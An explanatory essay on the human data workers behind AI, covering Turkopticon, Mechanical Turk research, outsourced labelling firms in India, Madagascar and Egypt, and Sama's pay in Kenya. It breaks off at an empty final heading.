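Turkopticon began as a browser add-on that Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built in 2008, when both were starting graduate school. Requesters could see a worker's approval rating, but workers could not see how often a requester rejected work. The add-on displayed workers' reviews of a requester beside that requester's tasks. Workers scored requesters on communication, generosity, fairness and how promptly they paid.

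Turkopticon's founders hoped to embarrass Amazon into building its own version. In an interview published by IG Metall (2013), Silberman said that Amazon's executives instead told people that "the community handles the problems". At its peak, 20,000 workers a month used Turkopticon. Reviews could warn them about a bad requester, but only after someone had worked for that requester unpaid, and they did not restore that person's rating.

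Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon*, describes how the project became a worker-led organisation. By 2019, its volunteers were burning out and Amazon had not changed the rules that caused the problems. Irani got a grant and invited everyone who had ever written a review to a series of workshops. Forty workers took part, and several formed a committee in which only workers could vote on key decisions. Volunteer software engineers maintained the code under the committee's direction.

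In 2020, the committee surveyed workers to find a cause that most of them supported. The workers disagreed about a fair minimum wage, but an overwhelming majority wanted to stop mass rejections. In its petition, the committee accepted that requesters should be able to reject bad work, but asked Amazon to count no more than about ten rejections a day towards a worker's rating when a requester rejected everything. With that limit, our worker with 1,000 approvals would have had a 99% rating after 80 rejections in one day, instead of 92.6%.

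A few thousand people signed, and Amazon's representatives met the committee but did not adopt the proposal. In 2022, a company called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks, worth only $700 in total. According to Turkopticon, Amazon acknowledged six months later that an error in the company's code had caused the rejections, but would not compensate workers for the lost pay or the damage to their ratings.

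Turkopticon had some smaller successes. It sent Amazon a weekly report on requesters with low approval rates and got some mistaken suspensions reversed. In 2024, it decided to help data workers on every platform, because Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where people labelled data for AI. Irani's account is detailed, but she co-founded Turkopticon and one of its organisers reviewed it.

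Some workers did not want an advocate. In *Voices of Workers*, Du and Lease (2023) studied 26 discussions on a Reddit forum for Mechanical Turk workers, mostly about journalists' requests for interviews. Many workers wanted to be paid for their time, and some found comparisons with slavery offensive. Others feared that bad publicity would drive requesters away and that good publicity would bring more competition for tasks. The study covered only people who posted on one forum, and one of them claimed that the highest earners were too busy to visit it.

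### Cooperation that the site did not show

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, researchers at Microsoft, found that Mechanical Turk workers were in contact with each other, although the platform had no built-in way for them to talk and many requesters imagined thousands of strangers working alone. They studied four platforms between 2013 and 2015, and their work led to the book *Ghost Work* (2019). In *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions*, Kaiser reports that the project included 2,762 surveys, 138 interviews in India and 52 in the United States.

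Only Mechanical Turk operated fully as an open marketplace. Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) offered similar small tasks but recruited workers through outside suppliers. LeadGenius, which found sales contacts for businesses, and Amara, which produced captions and translations, organised and distributed the work centrally and encouraged workers to collaborate.

In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) describe three kinds of cooperation, drawing mainly on interviews in India. The first was help with accounts and payments. Amazon had turned down Joseph, a student in Kerala, because his identity papers showed an old address, so he used another man's account and gave that man 20% of what he earned. Because of arrangements like this, a survey of accounts may not describe the people doing the work.

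Workers also told each other about good tasks. Fareed, who worked from Hyderabad, had friends who would ring his phone and hang up before he answered, a free signal to check the site. To see how common such sharing was, the researchers posted a HIT that paid 25 cents for marking one's location on a map. Of the 4,856 responses, 41% came from people who had found the task through a forum and 36% from people who had searched the site. This was the kind of quick, well-paid task that workers would share, so the proportion who came through forums was probably lower for ordinary work.

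Finally, they helped each other do the tasks. Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple who used UHRS, passed work back and forth because she was better at language and he was better at design. Other workers learned from friends how to search, use keyboard shortcuts or understand unfamiliar American products.

Cooperation among workers was probably not unique to Mechanical Turk, because the researchers also found it on platforms with quite different designs. About a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers had joined through a friend, and the share was even higher at LeadGenius. But some of the ways workers helped each other, such as renting accounts and checking a requester's reputation, were responses to Amazon's rules.

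### What requesters believed about workers

*The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 52 people in the United States who had bought data work for AI projects, 46 of them on Mechanical Turk. Most were researchers, and 14 worked on commercial products. Students on a graduate course did most of the interviewing and found many participants through their own contacts, so the sample does not represent requesters in general.

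Most of these requesters had only a vague idea of who did their tasks. Many thought of workers as "the general public", although Pew's survey had found them to be younger and better educated than other working adults. Requesters rarely thought about the individual worker when the data were good, but talked about cheats and "bad actors" when they were bad. Some academics were annoyed that people took part in their studies for money.

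Requesters used rough tests to keep out bad workers. One required an approval rating of 95%, another 98% and another 99%. The minimum number of previous tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. Some requesters accepted only native English speakers, or judged language ability by a worker's country. After the work came in, they looked for wrong answers to trick questions, suspicious patterns of clicks, or answers that arrived too quickly. A skilled worker who had drawn thousands of boxes around objects could fail a speed check based on how long the task took a beginner.

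Some requesters also compared each answer with the majority's and rejected those that differed. This makes sense for identifying a dog in a photograph, but on a question such as whether a post is offensive, it can punish workers for an honest minority view and remove that view from the data. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection would also lower the worker's approval rating, which the next requester might take as evidence of carelessness.

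Requesters on other platforms can also use majority votes and trick questions, so these problems are not unique to Amazon's site. The site's design was more to blame for how little requesters knew about workers, because it hid nearly everything about them except their record. On Upwork, a freelance marketplace where workers have public profiles, requesters could look at a person's previous work before hiring them.

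## How far did research rest on one marketplace, and how does that distort the picture?

Several literature reviews suggest that most research on small paid online tasks in the 2010s used Mechanical Turk, although none gives an exact share for studies of workers. Researchers less often studied the employees of outsourcing firms, whom they could not reach by posting a task on the site. Pay estimates from Mechanical Turk may therefore be too high or too low for data workers in general. Studies of that site alone also cannot show whether data work pays badly because the workers are contractors or because AI companies outsource it.

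### A warning from 2013

As early as 2013, Vakharia and Lease warned in *Beyond AMT* that a "near-exclusive focus" on Amazon's site would shape the questions researchers asked about crowdwork. They compared the field to a programmer who had only used Basic, an early and simple programming language, or to somebody who knew no search engine except AltaVista. Such a person could easily mistake the limits of one product for those of the technology.

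In studies on Mechanical Turk, researchers often assumed that workers were interchangeable, unreliable and likely to leave at any moment. This made some sense because requesters could learn so little about workers on the site, but it also determined what the researchers worked on. They invented ways to check every answer because they did not trust workers, and looked for ways to break complicated jobs into simple ones because they did not expect workers to have particular skills. Adar complained in 2011 that such work amounted to "writing the user's manual for MTurk".

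Vakharia and Lease examined seven other platforms to show what else was possible, using news articles, industry reports, research papers and the companies' websites. They sent their analysis to each company, and four replied.

Other platforms worked very differently from Mechanical Turk. CloudFactory, based in Nepal, hired people only after a test, a Skype interview and another test, then put them in teams whose leaders held weekly meetings. MobileWorks priced each task by the time it should take and the usual hourly wage where the worker lived, and it promoted its best workers to managers. On oDesk, a freelance marketplace that later became part of Upwork, workers could charge by the hour and show their work history on a public profile. Those in the United States and Canada who worked at least 30 hours a week could get group health insurance.

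Some platforms also handled disputed work differently from Mechanical Turk. On Clickworker, a worker had to redo a rejected task, and the platform's own staff checked the result. On MobileWorks, workers who disagreed with the majority answer could ask a manager to decide. The mass rejections that did so much damage on Mechanical Turk therefore came from Amazon's rules, and other companies had already tried different ones.

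Much of this information came from the companies themselves, and Vakharia and Lease did not ask workers whether the pay was fair or the managers helpful. They had also chosen the seven platforms partly for their resemblance to Mechanical Turk, so the full range of data work was probably wider than their study showed. The alternatives were not entirely separate from Mechanical Turk either, because CrowdSource, which specialised in writing, recruited its workers there, and CrowdComputing Systems recruited some of its workers there.

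### What the literature reviews counted

Vakharia and Lease did not count how many studies used each platform. Later reviews give a better idea, though each has gaps.

For *What Shapes Work on Online Labour Markets?*, Hertwig and Papsdorf (2023) searched a large database of academic publications for terms such as "crowd work" and "gig work". They screened the 1,800 most relevant of 5,373 results and kept 235 publications from 2010 to 2020, which covered many kinds of platform work, including taxi rides and food delivery. For small jobs, they found that researchers had mainly studied Mechanical Turk and ride services such as Uber. They describe a general focus on "lighthouse" platforms, the best-known few, but give no figure for Mechanical Turk.

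The publications that Hertwig and Papsdorf reviewed covered the world unevenly. Of those that named a region, 48 dealt with the Americas, mostly the United States, 34 with Asia and 28 with Europe. Hertwig and Papsdorf call Africa and Australia "rather neglected". Because they included only publications in English, the imbalance probably looks worse than it was.

*Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) similarly judged that most research on who the workers were had used Mechanical Turk. Fewer studies had covered other microtask platforms, and none had compared those platforms' workers country by country.

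Of the 22 studies in *Hourly Wages in Crowdworking*, a 2022 meta-analysis of crowdwork pay, 13 include Mechanical Turk, and eight of those cover no other platform. Most of the remaining nine used freelance marketplaces or did not name their platform. Every study that names a microtask platform includes Mechanical Turk. Some of the studies share data, so there are fewer than 22 independent sources.

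The only broad count by platform comes from *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju, 2023), which reviewed 171 articles from 2012 to 2021. Of these, 102 (60%) used Mechanical Turk and 23 (13%) used CrowdFlower, which the data company Appen later bought. These figures show which platforms researchers used, but most researchers who use a crowdwork site want workers to test a design or label data, and are not studying the workers themselves. The review also covered only articles that mentioned a pilot study, a trial run before the main one.

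Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers from 2015 to 2024. The 34 papers from the first three years dealt mainly with platforms such as Mechanical Turk, but from 2018 onwards, more papers covered workers in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The United States still led with 26 papers, compared with six that mentioned Africa. Rahman and Sultana sorted the papers by date, place, people, topic, purpose and method, but not by platform.

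A more basic limitation of all these reviews is their search terms. Hertwig and Papsdorf searched for "crowd work", "gig work" and close variants, and Rahman and Sultana for "crowdwork", "ghost work" and "crowdsourcing". An article about salaried staff who label images in an office might use none of these words, so the searches would miss it. The meta-analysis of wages looked only for crowdwork, which may explain why its list of studies names no outsourcing firm.

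The reviews therefore support the claim that Mechanical Turk dominated research on crowdwork, but they cannot show how much of the research on data workers was about crowdwork. No review appears to have counted studies by the type of company the workers worked for. The best evidence on this point is the judgement of specialists such as Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, who write in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (2024) that discussions tend to leave out the employees of outsourcing firms.

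### Why researchers chose Mechanical Turk

Many researchers were customers of the site before they studied its workers. Computer scientists used it to label images and text, and psychologists to find people for experiments. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports that a Google Scholar search for "Mechanical Turk" found 1,080 items from 2010 and 5,520 from 2014. These figures count only mentions and are not compared with other platforms, but they show how quickly academics adopted the site.

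A later version of Vakharia and Lease's *Beyond Mechanical Turk* lists what researchers liked about Mechanical Turk. It was cheap and open to anyone, with a large and varied pool of workers. Workers appeared under pseudonyms, which made it easier to meet the rules for research on human subjects. Researchers could also screen workers with a test and reject poor work, a power that caused workers a lot of trouble.

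A researcher who already had an account could study the workers by posting another task, known as a HIT. One month of the survey used to estimate the site's population cost only about $141 in payments to workers. Du and Lease note that researchers building tools for the workers usually posted HITs to ask them what they needed. Browser plugins also made pay easy to measure, and produced almost three-quarters of the meta-analysis's data points on microtask wages. An outsourcing firm, by contrast, is unlikely to let an outside researcher install logging software on its office computers.

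Language also limited which platforms were studied. Mechanical Turk was an English-language site, and the academics who studied it mostly published in English, so French or Spanish platforms were harder for them to find and use.

Secrecy kept researchers out of outsourcing firms. According to Muldoon and colleagues, these firms have their staff sign non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to reveal what they work on. Platforms that technology companies run for their own use, such as Microsoft's UHRS, do the same. Mechanical Turk workers complained about requesters by name on public forums, but an employee who described a client's project could be breaking a contract. A researcher also needs the firm's permission to watch people at work in its offices.

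Finally, outsourcing firms may have seemed outdated. Vakharia and Lease cite a 2012 industry report in which Joseph Turian argued that crowdwork was more efficient than traditional outsourcing and was already taking market share from it. Researchers who believed this had little reason to study the firms.

### A study on three continents

In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) criticise this research most directly. They argue that earlier studies focused too narrowly on Mechanical Turk and similar marketplaces to give a proper understanding of how AI companies obtain human work. Their own study set out to cover more of the ways companies do this, with France, Madagascar and Venezuela as its three main cases.

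The researchers started in France in 2018 because most existing research was about English-speaking countries. They expected the trade in data work to partly follow language, since voice assistants and translation programs need workers who speak the language. They then found that French technology companies also bought data work from poorer French-speaking countries.

This led the researchers to Madagascar, a former French colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French. Its exports of computing services grew by 65% between 2005 and 2019. For comparison, they went to Egypt, which has a larger computing industry but few French speakers. They also studied Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America, where Venezuela became the main case because an economic crisis had pushed many people into online work. They compared it with 16 other countries in the region.

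In France, the researchers collected 908 questionnaires from workers on one platform and held 92 interviews with workers, technology companies and suppliers. In Madagascar, they collected 294 questionnaires, interviewed 215 people, 180 of them workers, and observed four companies in the capital. In Cairo, they interviewed managers at three companies. In Spain and Latin America, 2,428 workers on two international platforms filled in questionnaires, and 58 of them also gave interviews.

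Spanish-speaking platform workers were already online, so questionnaires and video calls reached them easily. The researchers considered these methods unsuitable for companies with offices, so they did most of the work in Madagascar in person. A study that relied entirely on online questionnaires could have missed these companies.

Marketplaces and other online platforms still supplied most of the data. Of the 3,630 questionnaires, 3,336 (92%) came from the platforms in France and the Spanish-speaking countries. The study's findings about firms with offices come mainly from Madagascar, with a few interviews in Egypt.

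### Contractor status or outsourcing?

Many earlier researchers argued that data workers were badly off because they lacked an employment contract and the protections that come with it. Tubaro and colleagues argue that the main cause is outsourcing itself. The *lead firm*, the company that builds the AI system, makes the profits, and people who work for its suppliers cannot claim a share of them, even if they have a contract.

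Evidence from Mechanical Turk cannot settle this disagreement. Everyone who worked there was an independent contractor, and nearly everyone was also working for a company that did not employ them. Because the two possible causes appeared together, data from the site cannot separate their effects.

Staff at outsourcing firms help separate the two because they have an employment contract but still work for a supplier. In Madagascar, these workers had steadier pay than people on marketplaces, but many were on short contracts and their wages rose more slowly than inflation. This suggests a contract solves only part of the problem.

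The study by Tubaro and colleagues does not establish that outsourcing is the main cause. That would also require a comparison group of data workers whom lead firms employ directly, ideally in the same country and doing the same tasks, which the study lacks. Pay in Madagascar may also be low simply because wages there are generally low. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies are not well suited to testing causes.

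### Where Mechanical Turk fits among the alternatives

The same study describes data work as a range between a market and a firm. Marketplace platforms such as Mechanical Turk are at one end, and firm-like platforms, which manage their own teams, are at the other. In between, chains of platforms, subcontractors and service providers share the recruiting, training and supervision. The researchers call this layered arrangement *deep labour* because it reminded them of the layered neural networks used in deep learning.

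Muldoon and colleagues sort data work into six types, based on whether the workers are independent contractors or employees, whether the AI company or an outside supplier organises the work, and whether that supplier specialises in AI data.

| Who organises the work | Independent contractors | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier with many kinds of work | General platform, such as Mechanical Turk | General outsourcing firm |
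| Outside supplier that specialises in AI data | AI data platform, such as Appen | AI data outsourcing firm, such as Sama |
| The AI company itself | Internal platform, such as Microsoft's UHRS | In-house staff |

Both schemes make Mechanical Turk look like a special case, at one end of the range and in one of the table's six boxes. The table includes data workers on an AI company's own payroll, while the range is mainly about how companies buy work from outside. But the range handles mixtures better. Appen, for example, began as a self-service marketplace but now also trains and supervises groups of workers for particular projects. It can move along the range, but it no longer fits neatly into one box. A chain of several suppliers is also hard to place in the table, because one supplier may employ its workers while another uses contractors. Muldoon and colleagues accept that their types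 are simplified and that real companies often combine them.

Researchers have classified CloudFactory in different ways. In 2013, Vakharia and Lease included it among "crowd work platforms", although it hired people by interview and organised them into teams. Muldoon and colleagues list it as an outsourcing firm. A literature search for "crowdwork" might miss a study that described CloudFactory as an outsourcing firm.

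### How much could the missing workers change average pay?

Suppose we divide all data work into segments, such as Mechanical Turk, other marketplaces and outsourcing firms. Call each segment's share of total working hours *s*ₖ and its average hourly wage *w*ₖ. The average wage for all data work is then:

*W* = Σ *s*ₖ*w*ₖ

The symbol Σ means that we add up the results for all segments. Now suppose a researcher knows only the wage on Mechanical Turk, *w*_M, and uses it for everyone. Because the shares add up to one, *w*_M is the same as Σ *s*ₖ*w*_M. The error is therefore:

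*w*_M − *W* = Σ *s*ₖ(*w*_M − *w*ₖ)

Each segment adds to the error according to its size and how far its wage is from Mechanical Turk's. If the total is positive, the researcher's estimate is too high.

Here is an example with invented numbers, including a small group of highly paid experts such as doctors or programmers:

| Segment | Share of hours | Hourly wage | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
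| Mechanical Turk | 20% | $4 | $0 |
| Other marketplaces | 30% | $1 | +$0.90 |
| Outsourcing firms | 49% | $2 | +$0.98 |
| Expert contractors | 1% | $40 | −$0.36 |
| All data work | 100% | $2.48 | +$1.52 |

The true average is $2.48, so an estimate of $4 is $1.52 too high. But if experts did 9% of the work and outsourcing firms 41%, the average would be $5.52, and the same estimate would be $1.52 too low. With experts at 5% and firms at 45%, the estimate would be exactly right by accident. These examples differ only in the size of the two segments, and all wages stay the same.

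The real shares of data workers on Mechanical Turk and elsewhere are unknown, so we cannot tell whether Mechanical Turk's wages are too high or too low as an estimate for all data workers. Wages are also hard to compare because Mechanical Turk had no single wage, and Americans earned far more there than Indians. Outsourcing firms often pay a monthly salary in local currency, and a salary that looks low in dollars may buy more where the worker lives.

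The answer also depends on whether the shares count people or hours. Counting people gives marketplaces more weight, because someone who tries a site for one afternoon counts as much as a full-time employee. The formula works only for means, and many studies report medians, which can't be combined this way.

This error comes on top of any error in measuring pay on Mechanical Turk itself, where estimates ranged from about $2 to $6 an hour. More careful measurement on the site could narrow that range but would provide no information about the missing segments.

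For some questions, though, the direction of the error is clear. The share of data workers with an employment contract was zero on Mechanical Turk and can't be lower in any other segment, so using Mechanical Turk as a guide can only make such contracts look rarer than they are. It probably also exaggerates the share of data workers who live in the United States, but that is less certain because it depends on the size of each segment.

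### How fair is the criticism?

Some studies looked beyond Mechanical Turk. The ILO surveyed workers on five platforms, and Gray and Suri studied four, two of which organised the work centrally. Fairwork (2022), a research project that rates working conditions, scored 15 platforms for remote work, including Mechanical Turk, Upwork and the data-labelling platform Remotasks. It rated them on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and found that most fell well short of basic standards. These projects were much broader than a survey posted as a HIT, but they still covered mostly marketplaces and hardly any outsourcing firms with offices.

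While some researchers were surveying Mechanical Turk, others were studying outsourcing firms. The group that developed the six-part typology did fieldwork on outsourcing in East Africa between 2010 and 2014. The gap may therefore have arisen partly because one set of researchers wrote about crowdwork and another about outsourcing, and few readers followed both.

Research with this narrow focus can still be right about Mechanical Turk. The finding that a requester who offered lower pay lost few workers, for example, is good evidence about a marketplace for small, one-off tasks. It does not show that an outsourcing firm could cut its staff's salaries and lose equally few people, because employees face a different choice from workers picking their next task.

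The newer studies also have problems. The most recent fieldwork by Muldoon and colleagues took place at a single company, Sama, in April and May 2023, when they visited three of its offices in Kenya and Uganda and interviewed 46 workers and managers. A company that admits researchers may treat its staff better than one that turns them away. Sama may also be unusual in what it promised workers. Vakharia and Lease had named it, under its earlier name Samasource, among the companies that promised humane conditions or a living wage.

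Tubaro and colleagues deliberately chose three very different countries rather than typical ones. They warn that their data can't be strictly compared across countries because they used different methods in each. The number of questionnaires also doesn't measure the size of each workforce. They collected eight times as many in Spain and Latin America as in Madagascar, but an online questionnaire reaches people far more easily than a visit to an office.

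Case studies like these can still disprove a general claim. A few companies in Madagascar are enough to show that some data workers have employment contracts, managers and colleagues in the same room. To find out what share of data workers have such jobs, researchers would need a survey that samples firms as well as platforms.

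## What is data work like inside outsourcing firms?

Data workers at an outsourcing firm get a monthly wage, a computer, colleagues and a manager, none of which came with a task on Mechanical Turk. They also have a daily target, which managers may raise once most workers can meet it. Pay is usually steadier than on a marketplace, though not always higher, and many jobs last only as long as a client's project. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and visits at a few companies, so it is better at showing how firms organise the work than how common each practice is.

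### From contract to training

AI companies have increasingly moved labelling from crowdwork sites to outside firms, ostensibly for better quality control, according to *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced labelling in India. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, describe what happens to a project once it is outsourced. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they interviewed 25 Indian labellers, ten people who ran or managed labelling projects in several countries, and 12 practitioners who relied on labelled data. Most of the labellers marked up street scenes for self-driving cars. The three researchers worked at Google, which itself buys data work, but they found the labellers through a recruitment agency, so employers did not choose who took part.

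A project begins with a contract for a large batch of data. The client supplies the images and a guideline for labelling them, and asks for delivery by a certain date. Unlike a requester who posted HITs, the client also pays the firm to recruit and train the labellers, check their work and answer questions.

Anyone who met a requester's conditions could accept a HIT, but the Indian firms interviewed their labellers, usually in several rounds. All 25 labellers had a degree, mostly in engineering. One manager said firms used the degree as a quick way to find people who could understand written instructions and use a computer. Some candidates also had to write a short program at the interview, although none of the 25 needed to program on the job. One labeller said firms preferred new graduates because they were cheaper, and hired experienced people mainly for short projects.

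Many of the labellers had hoped the job would lead to a career in AI engineering, and the technical interview probably encouraged that hope. Only one had moved into data science, and he owed this to online courses in data analysis.

New recruits usually had about two weeks of general training, then a few days on the guideline before each project. When a deadline was close, some firms skipped the guideline training and had newcomers sit beside someone who already knew the work. The general training did not cover everything that mattered. One man spent two weeks working out the keyboard shortcuts in his firm's software, which made him much faster. Mechanical Turk workers often learned such things from friends or forums, and a firm's training programme does not necessarily teach them any better, but a new labeller at a firm can ask the person at the next desk.

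### How a daily target works

The labellers' day started with a meeting or an email from the team leader, who handed out the day's images. Unlike Mechanical Turk workers, they could not pick or return tasks, and they had to label a certain number of images by the end of the day.

Team leaders often set a labeller's target by giving a sample of the new images to a fast, an average and a slow labeller, and averaging how many they complete. Some people will therefore struggle to meet it. The target also ignores differences between tasks if a firm reuses it. One labeller had the same target for drawing boxes around objects as for *semantic segmentation*, which means assigning every pixel in the image to a category and takes much longer.

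Firms commonly raised the target as soon as most labellers could meet it. One woman's target started at 30 images a day, rose to 40 the next week, then to 50, and finally to 65. Part of such a rise may be fair, because people get faster with practice. But who benefits from the extra speed depends on how the work is paid. On Mechanical Turk, a worker who doubled her speed doubled her hourly pay, as long as she could find enough tasks. For a labeller on a fixed salary, the firm's cost is:

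labour cost per image = daily wage ÷ images labelled per day

When the daily target rises from 30 to 65 images, the labour cost of each image falls by 54%, because the worker's wage stays the same. One labeller would take about 333 working days to finish a batch of 10,000 images at 30 a day, and about 154 at 65 a day. Labellers who consistently met their targets received praise in meetings or emails, but no bonus.

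No labeller reported a formal penalty for missing the target, but they still had to finish the work, so they stayed late. They typically worked eight to ten hours a day and sometimes 12, and none received extra pay for extra hours. The woman with the rising target had a job that officially ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. but took up to 11 hours. On the longest days, she therefore worked about 13 unpaid minutes for every official hour, compared with about 20 reported by crowdworkers in the ILO's survey. A salary removes the unpaid search for tasks but does not guarantee pay for all working time.

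### Checks, corrections and delivery

Firms checked the work in three rounds. A quality analyst, usually one for every four or five labellers, checked every label. A labeller whose own target reached 65 images a day said that an analyst's target was 250, roughly the output of four labellers. A senior analyst or team leader then checked a random sample, and a project manager did the final check before delivery. By then about 98% of the work was usually correct, and some firms demanded no errors at all.

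Software checks found missing boxes and labels, but people caught mistakes that the software could not. One labelling program, for example, sometimes moved boxes out of place just before it crashed, and only an analyst who knew about the fault would think to look for it.

When a labeller made a mistake, an analyst sent the work back with comments explaining what was wrong, and the labeller corrected it the next morning. The correction did not count towards that day's target, so the labeller lost time but not pay. This was a much milder penalty than on Mechanical Turk, where a mistake could lead to rejection without pay.

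Labellers had less influence when the mistake was in the instructions. One team labelled the grass beside a road, and the client rejected the work because they had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guideline had not mentioned. One labeller pointed out that the two looked almost the same in some images. He also thought the distinction was pointless where a fence stood between the road and the grass, since the car would never drive there. His superiors treated this as laziness. Another labeller got a client to add a magnifying-glass button to its software, but he was the only one of the 25 to report such a success.

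Messages to the client had to pass through analysts and team leaders, who forwarded only the problems they could not solve. A Mechanical Turk worker could write directly to the requester, though many requesters did not reply. Workers in the firm get quick answers to everyday questions through this chain of command, but it can stop a good objection from reaching the person who wrote the guideline.

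For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did fieldwork at two labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, that recruited people from poor or vulnerable groups. They also interviewed managers at three larger companies and engineers at a computer vision company in Berlin, to trace how categories passed from client to labeller. They found that clients imposed their categories on labellers. Managers turned the clients' wishes into instructions and quality standards, which labellers had to follow whether or not the categories fitted the picture.

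If the client's guideline defines the right answer, a figure such as 98% accuracy measures how well labellers followed the guideline, and labels can score perfectly even when the categories are badly chosen. The bias here could come from the client, whereas researchers who study data quality often worry about the labellers' personal biases. Outsourcing firms did not create this problem, since requesters on Mechanical Turk also chose their own categories.

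### What happens when the project ends

Managers told Wang and colleagues that labellers typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. Many became quality analysts after about six months, which brought a pay rise, but only two of the 25 had gone beyond senior analyst. One woman said that no firm had ever raised her salary except when promoting her. About a third of the group had lost a job during the pandemic, in some cases because the firm had lost its client.

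Keeping the work inside the AI company does not necessarily give data workers better prospects. In *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*, Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024) studied a start-up in Bangalore that tells online shops how their competitors price the same products. About 20 in-house analysts matched products across websites, checked the software's matches and made the matches it could not. One researcher spent six weeks in 2021 as a remote intern on the team, and the pair interviewed 20 current and former members.

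As the company turned the job into a set of fixed rules, it came to see the work as less skilled, and it kept the analysts apart from the technical team. The company built the AI and employed these workers itself, which suggests that outsourcing does not fully explain why data work is a poor job. However, this was one small company, and three of the people interviewed had moved from the data team into other parts of it, which hardly any of the outsourced labellers had managed to do.

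Personal relationships can also partly replace formal rights. For *Cleaning up data work* (2024), Shestakofsky spent 19 months inside a San Francisco start-up whose data workers were contractors in the Philippines. The American managers tried to make their dealings with them fun and friendly, which drew attention away from the huge inequality between the two groups. The workers treated the managers as generous patrons and presented themselves as grateful. Shestakofsky argues that this encouraged managers to feel responsible for the workers' welfare.

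The workers' approach makes sense for people without an employment contract. It would hardly have been possible on Mechanical Turk, where requesters knew little about workers. But goodwill is weak protection, since a manager can withdraw it or leave the company.

### Madagascar and Egypt

In Madagascar, local companies that had run call centres and entered data for foreign clients since the 1990s added AI work to their services. Many people there cannot afford the home internet connection they would need to work on online marketplaces, but they can work on computers in a company's office.

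*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a workforce in Madagascar much like the Indian one. Nine out of ten workers were under 35, three-quarters had entered higher education, and more than two-thirds were men. Many saw the work as a first formal job after university. Few people with families took it, because the pay was low for the cost of living in the capital, Antananarivo.

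Most of these workers earned between €96 and €126 a month, according to The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, in which two of the researchers describe the fieldwork. On a 40-hour week, that would be about 55 to 73 cents an hour. Around half of the pay was a performance bonus, so a worker on €110 a month could be sure of only about €55. Late payment was common.

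The researchers' accounts of job security differ. Tubaro and colleagues say that contracts were often short because foreign demand fluctuated, but according to The Conversation, workers in the formal sector generally had permanent jobs. These accounts could both be true of different companies, since the fieldwork covered formal and informal firms. In some tiny informal firms, a person with a good reputation on an international marketplace accepted tasks there and shared them among relatives and friends, who worked without contracts in a living room or a cybercafe.

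French clients managed much of the work themselves, setting standards and supervising closely, which left few management jobs for local people. Workers could move sideways, for example from labelling images to checking users' posts, but seldom up. French owners also held 26 of the 48 digital service companies in Madagascar's tax-free zones, while Malagasy owners held nine. Casilli and colleagues argue that the clients treated these workers almost as their own employees while avoiding the duties that French law would have imposed.

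In Egypt, small firms did data work for clients in China and the Gulf. Some hired mostly young, unmarried women with university degrees, who stayed for two or three years before starting a family or moving away. This account is less reliable than the one from Madagascar because the researchers interviewed no workers and spoke to managers at only three companies in Cairo.

### The shop cameras

In Madagascar, people on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched images from security cameras in French shops to spot possible shoplifting. Several retail chains had installed these "smart" cameras, which were supposed to detect it and alert a guard automatically.

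This is a clear case of AI impersonation. In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) studied the camera system and an automated checkout terminal, tracing the work from the French companies to the Malagasy workers. They conclude that commercial AI of this kind moves service jobs to poorer countries, through a longer chain of suppliers, rather than removing them.

The case is strong evidence about this one product, but it does not show how many other "automatic" systems depend on hidden workers, or for how long. Some companies use people at the start while they collect examples to train the software, as the French scheduling company Julie Desk did. Even if that was the plan here, customers were sold an automatic system that in fact relied on people, and shoppers had no reason to think that someone in Madagascar was watching them.

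Low wages make such a service affordable. Euronews (2026) describes a pharmacist in Paris who pays €200 a month to add AI to her cameras. There is no indication that her system uses workers abroad, but €200 is more than the monthly wage of one Malagasy data worker. A shop would need more than one worker to cover all its opening hours, but if each worker could watch several shops at once, a company could offer human monitoring for the same price as software.

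The researchers heard about a possible second case in Egypt, where the owner of a data company said that workers in a Cairo suburb checked pictures from Chinese face recognition cameras. They could not establish whether these workers were correcting a real system, which would be verification, or recognising the faces themselves.

### Sama's wages in Kenya

The best-known outsourcing firm in AI is Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has offices in East Africa. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Sama's Kenyan employees had earned less than $2 an hour for reading and classifying disturbing text, work that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT safer. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) cites this investigation and also notes that Fairwork found "a broader culture of fear" at Sama, although its managers engaged with the findings and promised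 improvements.

Sama describes itself as an ethical company, and its supporters can cite different figures. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reports average pay in entry-level jobs of $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Employees also had health care and a pension, and stayed for an average of 25 months.

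Sama's pay was both generous compared with the Kenyan minimum wage and below $2 an hour. Employees typically worked 22 nine-hour shifts a month, or 198 hours, so $301 a month is about $1.52 an hour, or $1.71 if each shift included an unpaid hour's break. This is close to the $1.67 an hour that the median Indian worker on Mechanical Turk earned in 2017, counting unpaid time, though the two figures come from different countries and Sama's includes benefits.

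### A randomised trial of a data job

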